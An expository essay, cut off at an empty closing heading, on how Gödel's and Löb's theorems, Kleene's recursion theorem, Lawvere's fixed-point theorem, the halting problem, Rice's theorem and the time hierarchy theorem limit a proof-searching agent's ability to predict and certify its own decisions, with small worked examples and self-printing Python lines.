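# Diagonal and fixed-point limits on an agent predicting and certifying itself

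## Prediction, certification and programs that refer to themselves

Several theorems of twentieth-century logic limit what a reasoning system can find out about itself. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal theory with a mechanical list of axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic has true sentences it cannot prove. Alan Turing's work of 1936–37 led to the result that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop (the halting problem). Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory of Gödel's kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for sentences S that it already proves. William Lawvere described a single pattern behind many such arguments in 1969. These theorems are narrower than the conclusion people often draw from them, that no mind or machine can fully know itself, and what follows from them depends a good deal on the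 kind of self-knowledge at issue.

A small example helps to keep the kinds apart. Let A be a program that reads a description of an offer and outputs 1 to accept it or 0 to refuse. A is deterministic, so the same offer always gets the same output. It holds a list of axioms, ordinary arithmetic among them, together with rules of inference, and it decides by going through every proof those rules allow, shortest first, up to a length of a million symbols. If one of them proves that accepting will bring in more than it costs, A outputs 1. If the search reaches its limit without such a proof, A outputs 0. (No real computer could finish the search. For now it matters only that the search ends.)

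Self-prediction means that A works out what its own output will be before it acts, while self-certification means that A proves, by its own methods of proof, that those methods or its own behaviour are reliable. Knowing whether A can do one doesn't tell us whether it can do the other.

Suppose someone adds to A's list the false axiom that every offer brings in more than it costs. A can then find the proof it needs in a line or two for any offer, so it accepts them all. A trivial calculation, which A could do itself, predicts its output correctly every time, even though its reasoning for accepting the offers is unsound.

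The original A can prove that it will stop and output 0 or 1 on any offer, since this follows by ordinary arithmetic from the fixed limit on the search. This certifies something about A's own behaviour but doesn't show which output it will give. A stronger certificate would be a proof that everything A can prove is true, though by Löb's theorem A cannot produce one itself if its axioms are consistent. Such a proof would establish that A never accepts a losing offer, but whether A outputs 1 on a particular offer would still depend on the result of the search.

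### Programs as numbers

A is a total program, meaning it stops with an output on every input. Without the limit on proof length, it would be a partial program, which may run forever on some inputs. If no suitable proof exists for an offer, the unlimited version keeps searching and never outputs a refusal.

A language that allows programs to run forever can include a universal program, which takes the description of any program in the language, plus an input, and runs it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* contrasts the primitive recursive functions with the partial computable functions. The primitive recursive functions are roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before the loop begins. They are all total, meaning defined for every input, and no single function in the class can compute all the others. The partial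 computable functions do include a universal function, but some of its runs never end.

"The description of any program" means a number, called the program's index. To compute it, we number the symbols of the programming language, so that a program becomes a finite sequence of numbers. We then add one to each entry, use the results as exponents of successive primes, and multiply. The sequence 2, 0, 1 becomes 2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600. Factoring 600 gives back the exponents 3, 1, 2, and subtracting one from each recovers the sequence. φₑ denotes the function that the program with index e computes. Every computable function has infinitely many indices, because a programmer can always pad a program with steps that add something and then subtract it again, which changes the program's text but not its behaviour.

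A finished run of a program is a finite sequence of steps, so it too has a number. Stephen Kleene used this in 1936 to define a relation, now called the T-predicate, that holds between e, x and s when s encodes a complete run of program e on input x. Checking whether it holds is routine and always finishes. "Program e stops on input x" then becomes "there is a number s such that T(e, x, s)", which is a sentence about whole numbers. "A outputs 1 on offer 600" can also be written as a sentence about whole numbers. A theory of arithmetic can therefore contain sentences about programs, including whichever program is using the theory.

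### Consistent but wrong

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms that a machine could write out, and rules of inference. A proof in the theory is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a rule. The standard example of a formal theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. Proofs can be coded as numbers, just as programs can, so "the theory proves φ" can be expressed as a sentence of arithmetic, written □φ.

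A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if it proves only true statements. Every sound theory is consistent, since two contradictory statements cannot both be true. But a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, a theory whose only axiom is "Paris is in Spain" is consistent, but its axiom is false.

Gödel's method produces a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to ¬□G, the statement that PA does not prove G. Higuchi (2026) separates the assumptions involved in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, then PA does not prove G, so G is true. Adding ¬G to PA as an axiom then gives a theory that is consistent but has a false axiom. The theory is consistent because any contradiction derived from PA and ¬G could be turned into a proof of G in PA alone.

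Suppose A uses this enlarged theory and is offered a bet. A pays one coin today and gets ten back when a certain machine, which checks the proofs of PA one after another, finds a proof of G. The new axiom amounts to the claim that the machine will find one, so A has a short proof that accepting is profitable, and it accepts. The ten coins never arrive, and A's reasoning never produces a contradiction that would reveal the error. The enlarged theory lacks a property that Higuchi calls Σ₁-soundness, which means that whenever the theory proves that some search will succeed, the search does succeed. An agent that showed only that its axioms were consistent would not have shown that they were Σ₁-sound.

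### A program that contains its own description

Self-reference itself does not cause these limits, although it can seem impossible for a program to contain a full description of itself. To reason about itself, A needs such a description. Because the description is part of A, it seems that it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, raises a similar worry about machines that output their own description, since the builder would apparently have to know the finished machine in advance. The course notes *The Recursion Theorem* give a version about complexity, in which a machine ought to be more complicated than anything it makes and so could not make a copy of itself.

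All of these arguments fail, and one line of the programming language Python is enough to show it:

```
d = 'd = %r; print(d %% d)'; print(d % d)
```

When run, the program prints exactly this line. The first half stores a template under the name d. In the template, %r marks a gap that Python fills with a quoted copy of whatever it receives, and %% becomes a single percent sign. The second half fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is "d = ", then the template in quotation marks, then "; print(d % d)".

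The program has 41 characters and its stored template has 21, so the template is not a full copy of the program. It has a gap where a smaller copy would go. The program uses the template twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as plain text to quote, and produces the complete description only when it runs. A program does not have to be longer or more complex than what it prints. For example, an instruction of fewer than twenty characters can print a million zeros.

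Printing is only one of the things a program can do with its own text. This one measures it:

```
d = 'd = %r; me = d %% d; print(len(me))'; me = d % d; print(len(me))
```

It builds its complete source under the name "me", counts the characters and prints 69, which is correct.

Kleene proved the general result in 1938. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that it first appeared without any announcement, stated and proved in the last two lines of a section of a short paper on another subject. In one standard form:

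For every partial computable function f(x, y), there is an index n such that φₙ(y) ≃ f(n, y) for every y.

The sign ≃ means that either both sides have the same value or neither has a value. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes f as a "blueprint" that specifies what a program should do with its own code, x, and an ordinary input, y. For every blueprint, some program carries it out with its own index as x.

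The proof uses a mechanical procedure for turning a two-input program t into a one-input program by fixing its first input at some number u. Let S(t, u) be the index of the new program. For any blueprint f, we can write a two-input program that takes t and y, computes S(t, t), and then runs f on S(t, t) and y. Let e be the index of this program, and let n = S(e, e), the index of the program we get by fixing e's first input at e. Running program n on y is then the same as running program e on the pair e and y, which gives f(S(e, e), y), or f(n, y).

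The Python line has the same structure, with the template as e and the template filled with itself as S(e, e). The argument depends on almost nothing about the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the theorem to two features of a system of computation, a numbering of its programs and a mechanical way of filling in inputs. Every general-purpose programming language has both. One consequence of the theorem is a program that stops when its input is its own index and runs for ever on any other input. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) likewise lists a self-recognising program among the theorem's applications.

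A second form of the theorem will matter for the fixed-point arguments: for any total program that rewrites programs, some program behaves exactly the same before and after the rewriting, though its text may well change. In Higuchi's example, the rewriting adds one to every index. This changes every index, but there must still be an index e for which programs e and e + 1 compute the same function.

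The blueprint for A is to decide about offer y by the procedure already described, with the code x available to the reasoning. Kleene's theorem turns this into an actual program that can use its complete source in its reasoning, and the regress does not arise. Such an A can check whether a given instruction occurs in its code, or simulate the first thousand steps it would take on an offer it has not yet received.

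The program that the theorem supplies has its own index as data, just as the template was data, and what it does with the index depends on the blueprint. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) informally describes the program as one that "knows its own index", which is a little too strong. The theorem also supplies a new program that has its own source code, rather than adding the code to an existing program that was built without it.

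Having the code is also different from having worked out what the code will do. If the blueprint is "run your own code on this offer to the end, then output the same answer", the construction produces a program that contains its full source, with no regress in the description. The regress occurs when the program runs. On every offer, it starts a run of itself, which starts another, and it never answers.

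### Questions for a claimed limit

Since A can contain its whole source, any limit on its self-knowledge has to come from somewhere else. A theorem that sets such a limit may apply to one agent or to all of them. The halting problem shows that no single method can correctly determine whether every program stops, but a method can still give the correct answer for A, which clearly always stops.

A proof that no program can do something, however long it runs, differs from a proof that a bounded agent, with fixed limits on time, memory or proof length, cannot do it by a deadline. A's output on a given offer is computable. But if A has one second to forecast the result of a search that takes a century, the obstacle is the deadline, and a faster machine or a shortcut through the search might remove it.

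Some of the theorems concern what an agent can prove, and others what it can compute without ever making a mistake. An agent can fall short of both standards and still be well informed. If A has refused 9,990 of the last 10,000 offers of some familiar type, it has good reason to assign a probability of about 99.9 per cent to refusing the next one, whether or not it can prove that it will.

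## The diagonal argument and Lawvere's fixed-point theorem

Many of the theorems that limit self-knowledge use the same trick, and a table of nine digits is enough to show it.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, is 0, 1, 0. Flipping each digit gives 1, 0, 1. This new row differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1 and from row 2 in column 2, so it isn't in the table. We could add it as row 3, but then every row would need a column 3, and flipping the longer diagonal would give another missing row.

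This table has room for only three of the eight possible rows, so it has to leave some out. The same method works on infinite tables, where we can't simply count. A diagonal argument is a proof that applies each item in a list to itself and changes the result to obtain something that cannot be in the list. Georg Cantor published the best-known version in 1891, though Paul du Bois-Reymond had anticipated him in the 1870s, according to *diagonal argument* in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab. Roberts (2021) notes in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* that Cantor used the letters m and w rather than digits.

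The changed digits don't have to lie on the diagonal. Yanofsky points out that we can take one digit from each column in any pattern, as long as we take at least one from every row. In the table above, we could take the digit in column 0 from row 2, the digit in column 1 from row 0 and the digit in column 2 from row 1. That gives 1, 1, 0. Changing each digit gives 0, 0, 1, which is another row missing from the table. Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference then plays any real part in these arguments.

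### From tables to fixed points

Let A be the set of labels used for both rows and columns, B the set of possible entries, and E(a, x) the entry in row a and column x. Each row is a function from A to B, since it gives an entry for every column label. A fixed point of a function g is an input that g returns unchanged. For example, squaring has the fixed points 0 and 1, while the function that swaps 0 and 1 has none.

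For ordinary sets, William Lawvere's theorem of 1969 comes to this:

If every function from A to B is a row of the table E, then every function g from B to B has a fixed point.

The proof takes four lines. Let g be any function from B to B.

1. Define a function h from A to B by h(x) = g(E(x, x)).
2. Some row a of the table is h, so E(a, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x.
3. Setting x = a gives E(a, a) = g(E(a, a)).
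4. So E(a, a) is a fixed point of g.

The limits come from the contrapositive of the theorem. If some function g from B to B has no fixed point, then no table with entries in B can have every function from A to B as a row. In the table of nine digits, g swaps 0 and 1, and h is the missing row 1, 0, 1. Lawvere (2006), in *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories*, a reprint of the 1969 paper with a new commentary, describes the diagonal argument as "just the contrapositive" of the theorem.

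The proof uses only the row for h, as both Yanofsky and Higuchi observe. To rule out a table, we therefore need to show only that it would contain h, not that it would contain every function.

### Agents that respond to predictions

Suppose each row is an agent and each column is a description of an agent, such as the index of its program. E(a, x) is agent a's output on description x, and the diagonal holds each agent's output on its own description. The function g maps a predicted output to the actual output given in response.

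The agent h receives a description x, predicts what the agent described by x would output given x, and outputs the result of applying g to that prediction. When h receives its own description, it predicts the output it is about to give. By line 3 of the proof, g must leave that output unchanged.

If g copies the prediction, every output is a fixed point of g. But if the only outputs are "accept" and "refuse", and g swaps them, g has no fixed point. Then h is a contrarian agent, which does the opposite of whatever prediction of its action it receives. It follows that h cannot be one of the agents in a table whose every entry is "accept" or "refuse", though this doesn't mean that a contrarian agent would do something impossible.

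Giving the agents more outputs doesn't guarantee a fixed point. With rock, paper and scissors, g can be "play whatever beats the predicted move", which has no fixed point. Higuchi proves that in ordinary sets the theorem's hypothesis holds only when B has exactly one element and A has at least one. If B contains two different elements, b₀ and b₁, the function g that sends b₀ to b₁ and everything else to b₀ has no fixed point. So, for ordinary sets, the theorem guarantees fixed points only for agents with one possible output, which are trivially predictable.

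Lawvere stated the theorem for categories, where one specifies a collection of objects and the permitted maps between them. Only the permitted functions then have to appear as rows, and only the permitted responses need fixed points. The entries in such a table can therefore take more than one value.

### Subsets, and programs that always stop

By Cantor's theorem, no set A has enough members to label all of its own subsets. Suppose each member of A labels a subset, and list these subsets in a table, writing each as a row of 0s and 1s with a 1 in the column of each member it contains. If every subset had a label, every function from A to {0, 1} would appear as a row, including the one made by swapping 0 and 1 in each entry on the table's diagonal. Where that row crosses the diagonal, its entry would have to equal its own swap, but swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point. The missing row represents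 the subset of members of A that do not belong to the subset they label. For example, if A is the natural numbers and 0 labels the even numbers, 1 the primes and 2 the empty set, the missing subset leaves out 0, which is even, and contains 1 and 2.

The same argument shows that no total program lists all the total programs that output only 0 or 1. Suppose a total program F(n, x) outputs only 0 or 1, and every total 0/1-valued program computes the function x ↦ F(n, x) for some n. The program that outputs 1 − F(n, n) on input n is also total and 0/1-valued, so it computes x ↦ F(k, x) for some k. On input k, this gives F(k, k) = 1 − F(k, k), which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

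Every program has a number, so the total 0/1-valued programs can be put in order, and a table of all their outputs exists as a mathematical object. But no program can compute that table. Suppose a programmer designs a language in which every program has to stop with 0 or 1, and writes an interpreter that runs any program in the language and always stops. The language must then leave out some total 0/1-valued program. One such program, which is easy to write in another language, takes a program's number, runs the interpreter on that program with its own number as input, and outputs 1 if the result is 0 and 0 if the result is 1.

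### Ways out of the contradiction

An agent can avoid the contradiction in three ways: its class can leave out h, it can sometimes give no output, or its outputs can be of a kind for which every permitted response has a fixed point.

The simplest option is to leave out h. Suppose we have a list of agents like A from the previous section, each with the same million-symbol limit but a different finite list of axioms, and the offers they receive are descriptions of agents on the list. Every agent stops, so one program can compute the whole table of their responses by running all the searches. The agent that responds to each description by doing the opposite of what the described agent does with it isn't on the list. A program can be written to behave that way, but it won't share the listed agents' design. The primitive recursive functions escape in the same way.

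Set theory deals with Russell's paradox in much the same way. The paradox concerns the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. In the table, the rows and columns are sets, and the entries record membership. As Higuchi explains, the usual axioms let us pick out part of a set we already have but don't provide a set for every condition we can state. The table therefore has no row for the paradoxical set.

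A second way to avoid the contradiction is to let programs run forever. If "no output" is a third possible entry, then it is a fixed point of swapping 0 and 1, because a program that waits for a result before swapping it gives no output when no result comes. This is why a universal program can exist. Its table includes the contrarian program, which gives no output when run on its own index. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) quotes Gödel's remark that it is "a kind of miracle" that the diagonal procedure does not lead outside the computable functions.

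A third entry doesn't help if an agent can respond to it. Yanofsky's example is a version of the liar paradox, "this sentence is false or meaningless". Some philosophers deal with the simpler "this sentence is false" by calling it meaningless, neither true nor false. That doesn't work here, because if the longer sentence is meaningless, it is true. The corresponding g sends "true" to "false" and the other two values to "true", so it again has no fixed point. Programs avoid this only because, as Turing's halting argument shows, they can't in general detect that another program will never answer.

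We can also change what the outputs are. Higuchi gives a full example in which outputs and agents are both sets of whole numbers, and we read an agent's numbers as instructions. In his coding, 14 means "always output 4" and 98 means "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". The agent {14, 98} therefore outputs {4} when its input is {1}, and {4, 7} when its input is {1, 2}. A function is permitted if each number in its output depends on finitely many numbers in the input, and adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output. Every permitted function is a row of the table, so every permitted response has a fixed point.

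But such an agent can't be contrarian. It can add 7 to its output because a prediction contains 7, but not because the prediction lacks it. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, use a related theorem of Tarski and Knaster to explain why logics without negation can avoid the paradoxes. The theorem is that if every collection of values has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, then any operation that preserves the ordering has a fixed point.

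Probabilities allow something closer to contrarian behaviour. Suppose an agent outputs the probability with which it will accept, and responds to a prediction p with 1 − p. Then p = 1/2 is a fixed point. The same holds for any continuous g from the interval [0, 1] to itself, meaning one without jumps, because its graph has to meet the line g(p) = p somewhere. With a jump it can fail: an agent that certainly accepts when p is below 1/2 and otherwise certainly refuses has no fixed point. (A forecast that comes true once the agent knows it is a fixed point of this kind, and has a section of its own below.)

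Lawvere's theorem derives fixed points from a table, but the existence of fixed points does not guarantee a table. *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere* (2020) proves from the standard axioms of set theory that no topological space A has a continuous map onto the space of all continuous functions from A to [0, 1]. In the ordinary mathematical setting, then, no continuous table can contain every continuous way of turning descriptions into probabilities. *The Countable Reals* (2024) constructs an unusual mathematical universe that does have a comparable table. In that universe, the whole numbers are enough to label every infinite sequence of points in [0, 1], and Lawvere's theorem then gives a short proof of Brouwer's theorem that every map from a cube to itself has a fixed point.

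Another construction, the reflective oracle, works for programs that can toss coins. It is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where the program may itself consult the device. When the probability is exactly p, the device may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the device about whether it will itself output 1 more than half the time, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the device answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, so the random answers are allowed and there is no contradiction. The 2017 post on the converse Lawvere problem shows that, with such a device, a single randomised program can reproduce the output probabilities of every randomised 0/1-valued program that uses the device. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) applies the idea to players who hold beliefs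 about one another's strategies. The beliefs it constructs are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on them but generally cannot determine how close its current guess is.

### How much the theorem unifies

nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* describes the diagonal arguments in the proofs of Cantor's theorem, the halting theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem as instances of Lawvere's theorem. Yanofsky fits more than a dozen results into the scheme and concludes that they reveal limitations rather than paradoxes. Lawvere's commentary says that he wanted to "demystify" the work of Gödel and Alfred Tarski by deriving it from some very simple algebra.

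The resemblance between the arguments is certainly there, but they ask for very different amounts of preparation.

| Result | Rows and columns | Response on the diagonal | What the application must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | Subsets of A; members of A | Swap "in" and "out" | Nothing further |
| Halting problem | Programs; program indices | Run forever if the answer is "stops", and stop otherwise | A numbering of programs and a universal program |
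| Tarski's theorem | Formulas with one gap; their code numbers | "Not" | Codes for formulas, and a theory that can calculate with them |
| Gödel's first theorem | Formulas with one gap; their code numbers | "Has no proof" | The same, plus a formula for provability and assumptions about the theory |

Higuchi accepts that all of them share the calculation, but holds that the mathematical substance of the logical applications lies in the extra steps. An example is Tarski's theorem, which says that a consistent theory of arithmetic has no formula True such that, for every sentence S, the theory proves "True(code of S) if and only if S". Suppose it had one. Let N(v) be the formula "putting the number v into the formula with code v gives a sentence whose code does not satisfy True". Let n be the code of N, and let L be the sentence N(n). The theory proves "L if and only if not True(code of L)".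 By assumption, it also proves "True(code of L) if and only if L", so it is inconsistent.

This works only if the theory can express the operation "put v into the formula with code v" and can prove the right result for each v. Peano arithmetic can do both, but this doesn't follow from Lawvere's theorem. The theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is too weak to handle codes in the required way, so the diagonal argument doesn't apply to it. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that this theory proves or refutes every sentence in its language.

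The coding lets us replace "is not true" with any other property. For every formula α with one gap, there is a sentence G such that the theory proves that G holds if and only if α holds of G's code. Logicians call this the diagonal lemma. Gödel's sentence comes from taking α to be "has no proof", and Löb's proof applies the lemma to a different formula.

Lawvere's proof of incompleteness also assumes that the theory proves "S has a proof" exactly when it proves S. If such a theory settled every sentence, its provability formula would be a truth predicate, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The theory must therefore leave some sentence unsettled. This assumption is stronger than consistency. Peano arithmetic plus ¬G, the enlarged theory that led A into a losing bet, is consistent, yet it proves that G has a proof without proving G. J. Barkley Rosser's improvement of Gödel's theorem covers that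 theory, but Higuchi notes that Rosser's result requires further argument.

Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, fits the scheme less well. The nLab entry lists it among the applications, but Lawvere writes in his appendix that it may require a specific relation between formulas and their numbers, which his version does not use. Higuchi says outright that we can't get it from the basic theorem just by choosing a different g. This matters for agents because the second theorem bears far more directly on self-certification than the first.

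Codes are assigned to the text of a formula, but the functions in Lawvere's theorem have no text, which creates another difficulty. Yanofsky's proof of the diagonal lemma treats all formulas that a theory proves equivalent as a single item. These formulas have different codes, so a statement such as "the code is 600" may be true of one and false of another, and an entry in the table can depend on which formula we pick. Higuchi avoids this problem by working with codes throughout.

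Programs raise the same difficulty. Kleene's theorem from the previous section covers every total rewriting of programs, including those that treat two programs differently when they behave identically. *The gate of self-address* (2026) argues that such rewritings fall outside Lawvere's scheme, in which a transformation can depend only on what a function does, and that Lawvere's theorem corresponds to a restricted form of a different result, Kleene's first recursion theorem. The difference matters in practice because an agent that can inspect its own source may respond to details of the text, as the Python program that counted its own characters did.

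A broader theorem can cover the coding if its hypotheses include codes. *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* (2026) adds codes to the abstract structure and recovers the usual diagonal lemma as a special case. By the paper's own account, its definition of a code structure is designed to be sufficient for the classical proof.

Lawvere's theorem also assumes more than its proof needs. Roberts considers functions between infinite sets that take each value only finitely many times. If F(a, x) is a table of whole numbers with this property, then F(a, a) + 1 also has the property and differs from every row. Lawvere's theorem doesn't directly apply, because it assumes that we can take a pair and keep only its first member. That function isn't allowed here, since infinitely many pairs share the same first member. The proof never discards part of a pair, but it does need to copy a description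 to use it for both the row and the column, much as the self-printing Python program used its template twice.

Abramsky and Zvesper extend the argument to two people. In any state of mind, Ann regards some of Bob's states of mind as possible. She believes a claim about Bob if it holds in all of those states, and assumes it if those are exactly the states in which it holds. Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler had shown that in any model of two such people, the model's own logical language can express a claim that neither of them assumes in any state. Abramsky and Zvesper turn this into a fixed-point theorem and reduce it to a one-person version of Lawvere's argument. The argument returns to Ann's own state through Bob's beliefs about her, so the diagonal entry for a state x of Ann's records whether, in x, she regards as possible some state of Bob's in which he regards x as possible.

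## What the halting problem says about predicting one's own output

Suppose we had a program H that solves the halting problem. Given any program p and input x, H always stops and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever" to describe what p does on x. We could then write a program q that takes the description of a program p and uses H to determine whether p stops when given its own description. If H outputs "stops", q loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", q stops at once.

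Now run q on its own description. If H's verdict is that q stops, q loops, and if the verdict is that q runs forever, q stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program can exist. (In terms of Lawvere's proof, q is the contrarian row h, with stopping and running forever in place of 0 and 1.)

Textbooks usually credit this theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, find neither the halting problem nor the self-referential proof there. Turing's machines print the digits of a number and are not designed to stop. He proved that no program can tell whether an arbitrary machine will keep printing digits forever, and used this to show that no program can tell whether a machine will ever print a 0. Kleene published the familiar argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins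 and Nenu still think Turing deserves qualified credit, because his printing problem is so close to the halting problem. If every program prints a special symbol just before it stops, a test for that symbol is also a test for stopping.

### From stopping to outputs

A halting tester would be of little use to A, the agent from the first section, because A clearly always stops. A would want to know whether it is going to output 1 or 0. It is tempting to blame the endless runs for the halting theorem and to expect that agents which always stop are predictable by some general method. But there is a second theorem:

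No total program correctly predicts every total program.

Suppose P were a total program that takes an index e and an input x and outputs whatever program e outputs on x, as long as program e is total and outputs only 0 or 1. (For any other program, P may output either digit.) P would then list all the total 0/1-valued programs, which the diagonal argument of the previous section showed to be impossible. Let d be the program that, on input x, runs P on (x, x) and outputs the other digit. P predicts the wrong digit for d when x is d's own index.

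The theorem applies only if P itself is total. The universal program correctly predicts every total program and always stops when it does so, but it isn't total, because it runs forever whenever the program it is running does, as with its own contrarian. The theorem therefore rules out a correct predictor that always answers, even about programs that never stop, where any answer would do. We can't fix the universal program by making it reject programs that aren't total, since no program can reliably tell which programs are total.

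The halting problem also doesn't rule out a predictor that may answer "don't know". It could run program e for a million steps, report the output if e halts by then, and otherwise answer "don't know". Such a predictor always stops and is never wrong, but it will often give no prediction.

*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) proves a similar result for agents that choose between 0 and 1. It shows that a method for predicting all their choices would also solve the halting problem, and concludes that "in general there is no algorithm that can predict how an agent will behave". The qualifier "in general" matters because the proof shows only that no single algorithm works for all agents. Each agent could still be predictable by some algorithm.

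### Rice's theorem

We may want to know more about a program than its outputs on particular inputs. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) says that automatic tests of a program's behaviour would be useful in specification and security, then gives Rice's 1953 theorem, which rules out general tests of this kind.

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, and non-trivial if some programs have it and some don't. By Rice's theorem, no program that halts on every input can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial semantic property.

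*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* derives this from Kleene's recursion theorem. Suppose a program D could test for the property, and choose a program a that has the property and a program b that lacks it. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that runs D on its own code, then behaves exactly like b if D classifies it as having the property, and exactly like a if D classifies it as lacking the property. The program therefore lacks the property in the first case and has it in the second, so D misclassifies it either way.

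The theorem covers some very simple properties. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of whether a program computes the function that adds one to its input. For agents, the examples would include "accepts at least one offer" and "never pays more than a hundred coins". A program can easily check whether another has fewer than a thousand instructions, or whether it stops within a thousand steps on a given input, so *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* goes too far when it concludes that programs are "completely nontransparent". Those two properties aren't semantic, because two programs can compute the same function with different texts and at different speeds. Even for semantic properties, a test that fails on some programs may work on the one we care about. If A only ever receives offers of up to a hundred characters, it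 has finitely many possible inputs, and running A on each would in principle answer any question about what it does.

### One program or all programs

By the halting theorem, for every predictor there is a program that it gets wrong. This is very different from claiming that there is a single program that every predictor gets wrong.

For any single program and input, some predictor correctly predicts whether the program halts. Take a program that searches for two primes that differ by 2 and have more than a trillion digits, and stops when it finds them. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many such pairs, so we may be unable to say whether the search will ever end. But it must either end or run forever, so either a program that always prints "stops" or one that always prints "runs forever" predicts it correctly. This argument doesn't tell us which of the two is correct.

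Whether one program's behavior can be predicted on all of its inputs depends on the program. Hamkins and Nenu point out that Davis originally defined a separate halting problem for each machine. If the machine is universal, its own halting problem is as hard as the general one, because its inputs include descriptions of all other machines. If the program is total, meaning that it halts on every input, its halting problem is trivial, and the program itself correctly predicts all its outputs. A can find out what it will do with an offer by running its search to the end.

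The halting problem is solvable for deterministic machines with a fixed amount of memory and no fresh input, using a program with enough memory to count their steps. Hamkins and Nenu observe that a run caught in a repeating loop is recognisable when it happens, and that the difficulty comes from runs that go on forever without repeating. A machine with fixed memory must eventually halt or repeat. With ten bits, it has only 1,024 possible states, so if it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same loop forever. But a thousand bits already allow about 10³⁰¹ states, and a count that high would never finish in practice.

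### Waiting for one's own simulation

Self-prediction requires A to know its output before it acts, but if A learns its output by running to the end, it has already made the decision. Simulating itself to the end first doesn't solve this. The program in the first section that ran its own code to the end never answered, and counting steps shows that no agent that must finish such a simulation before acting can ever act.

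Suppose such an agent acts on some offer after t steps. Its simulation runs the same program on the same offer, so the simulated run also has t steps, and the agent takes at least one step to simulate each of them. The agent then needs at least one more step to act, so it takes at least t + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it took t.

*Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* describes the regress of simulations inside a machine as copies of the machine's description spreading along its tape, each encoded more indirectly than the one before.

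The argument breaks down if the simulated agent differs from the real one. Suppose B is identical to A except that it searches only proofs of up to 1,000 symbols. By the time A reaches proofs of 1,001 symbols, it has already completed B's entire search, so A can always determine B's output with almost no extra computation. If B accepts, A has found the same proof and also accepts, but if B refuses, A may still accept or refuse.

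The argument also assumes that the agent works through its own run step by step. An agent may be able to calculate the answer more quickly, which raises the question of how much quicker a prediction can be than the decision it predicts.

### The time hierarchy theorem and Lloyd's argument

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that programs with more time can answer more questions, a result now called the time hierarchy theorem. Let T(n) be a limit on the number of steps for an input of length n, where T is reasonably easy to calculate. Then, roughly, there is a yes/no question that some program answers in somewhat more than T(n) steps but no program answers correctly for every input within T(n) steps.

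The proof uses the contrarian program again, now with a limit on the number of steps. Suppose P never takes more than a million steps and correctly predicts the output of every program that stops within 1,001,000 steps. As before, d copies its input, runs P and outputs the digit P did not predict. If the copying and the final swap take fewer than a thousand steps, d stops within 1,001,000 steps when run on its own index, so P must predict its output correctly. But d outputs the opposite of P's prediction, which is a contradiction. Any predictor that is right about all these programs must therefore sometimes take more than a million steps.

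Lloyd (2012), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to what he calls deciders, which receive a description of a problem and answer yes or no. If a decider hasn't answered after T steps, its silence counts as a no. All its decisions are then computable, since anyone can run it for T steps and look. Lloyd shows by the diagonal argument that no general method can always produce the answer within T steps, and concludes that such a method "must sometimes take longer than it takes d actually to make the decision". (He skips over the small overhead for copying and swapping.)

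He then draws two broader conclusions. In his summary, he writes that a decider can't know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process", and elsewhere that outsiders who want to predict our decisions must on average put in at least as much effort as we do. Neither claim follows from the proof, which shows that any one method must be slow on some decisions. It doesn't show that a particular decider's choices are among them, and it doesn't establish anything about average effort.

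An agent can sometimes predict its own output well before producing it. Suppose an agent C spends a million steps on each offer searching for proofs, then outputs 0 whatever it has found. Anyone who reads C's source can see that its only output instruction prints 0, and so can predict all its decisions in far less than a million steps. C can do this too. By Kleene's theorem, it can have access to its own source, and its programmer can add an opening step that checks whether the program has just one output instruction and, if so, records its prediction. C then has a correct prediction nearly a million steps before it acts.

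C doesn't seem to be deciding anything, because its search has no effect on the result. If so, Lloyd's bound can apply only to an agent whose work isn't wasted, and the length of a deliberation doesn't tell us how much of it was needed. Lloyd gives an example. For years he and his wife went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and then order the same half plate of chile rellenos. He felt that anything was possible until he chose, but his wife always knew what he would order.

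### Which agents the bound covers

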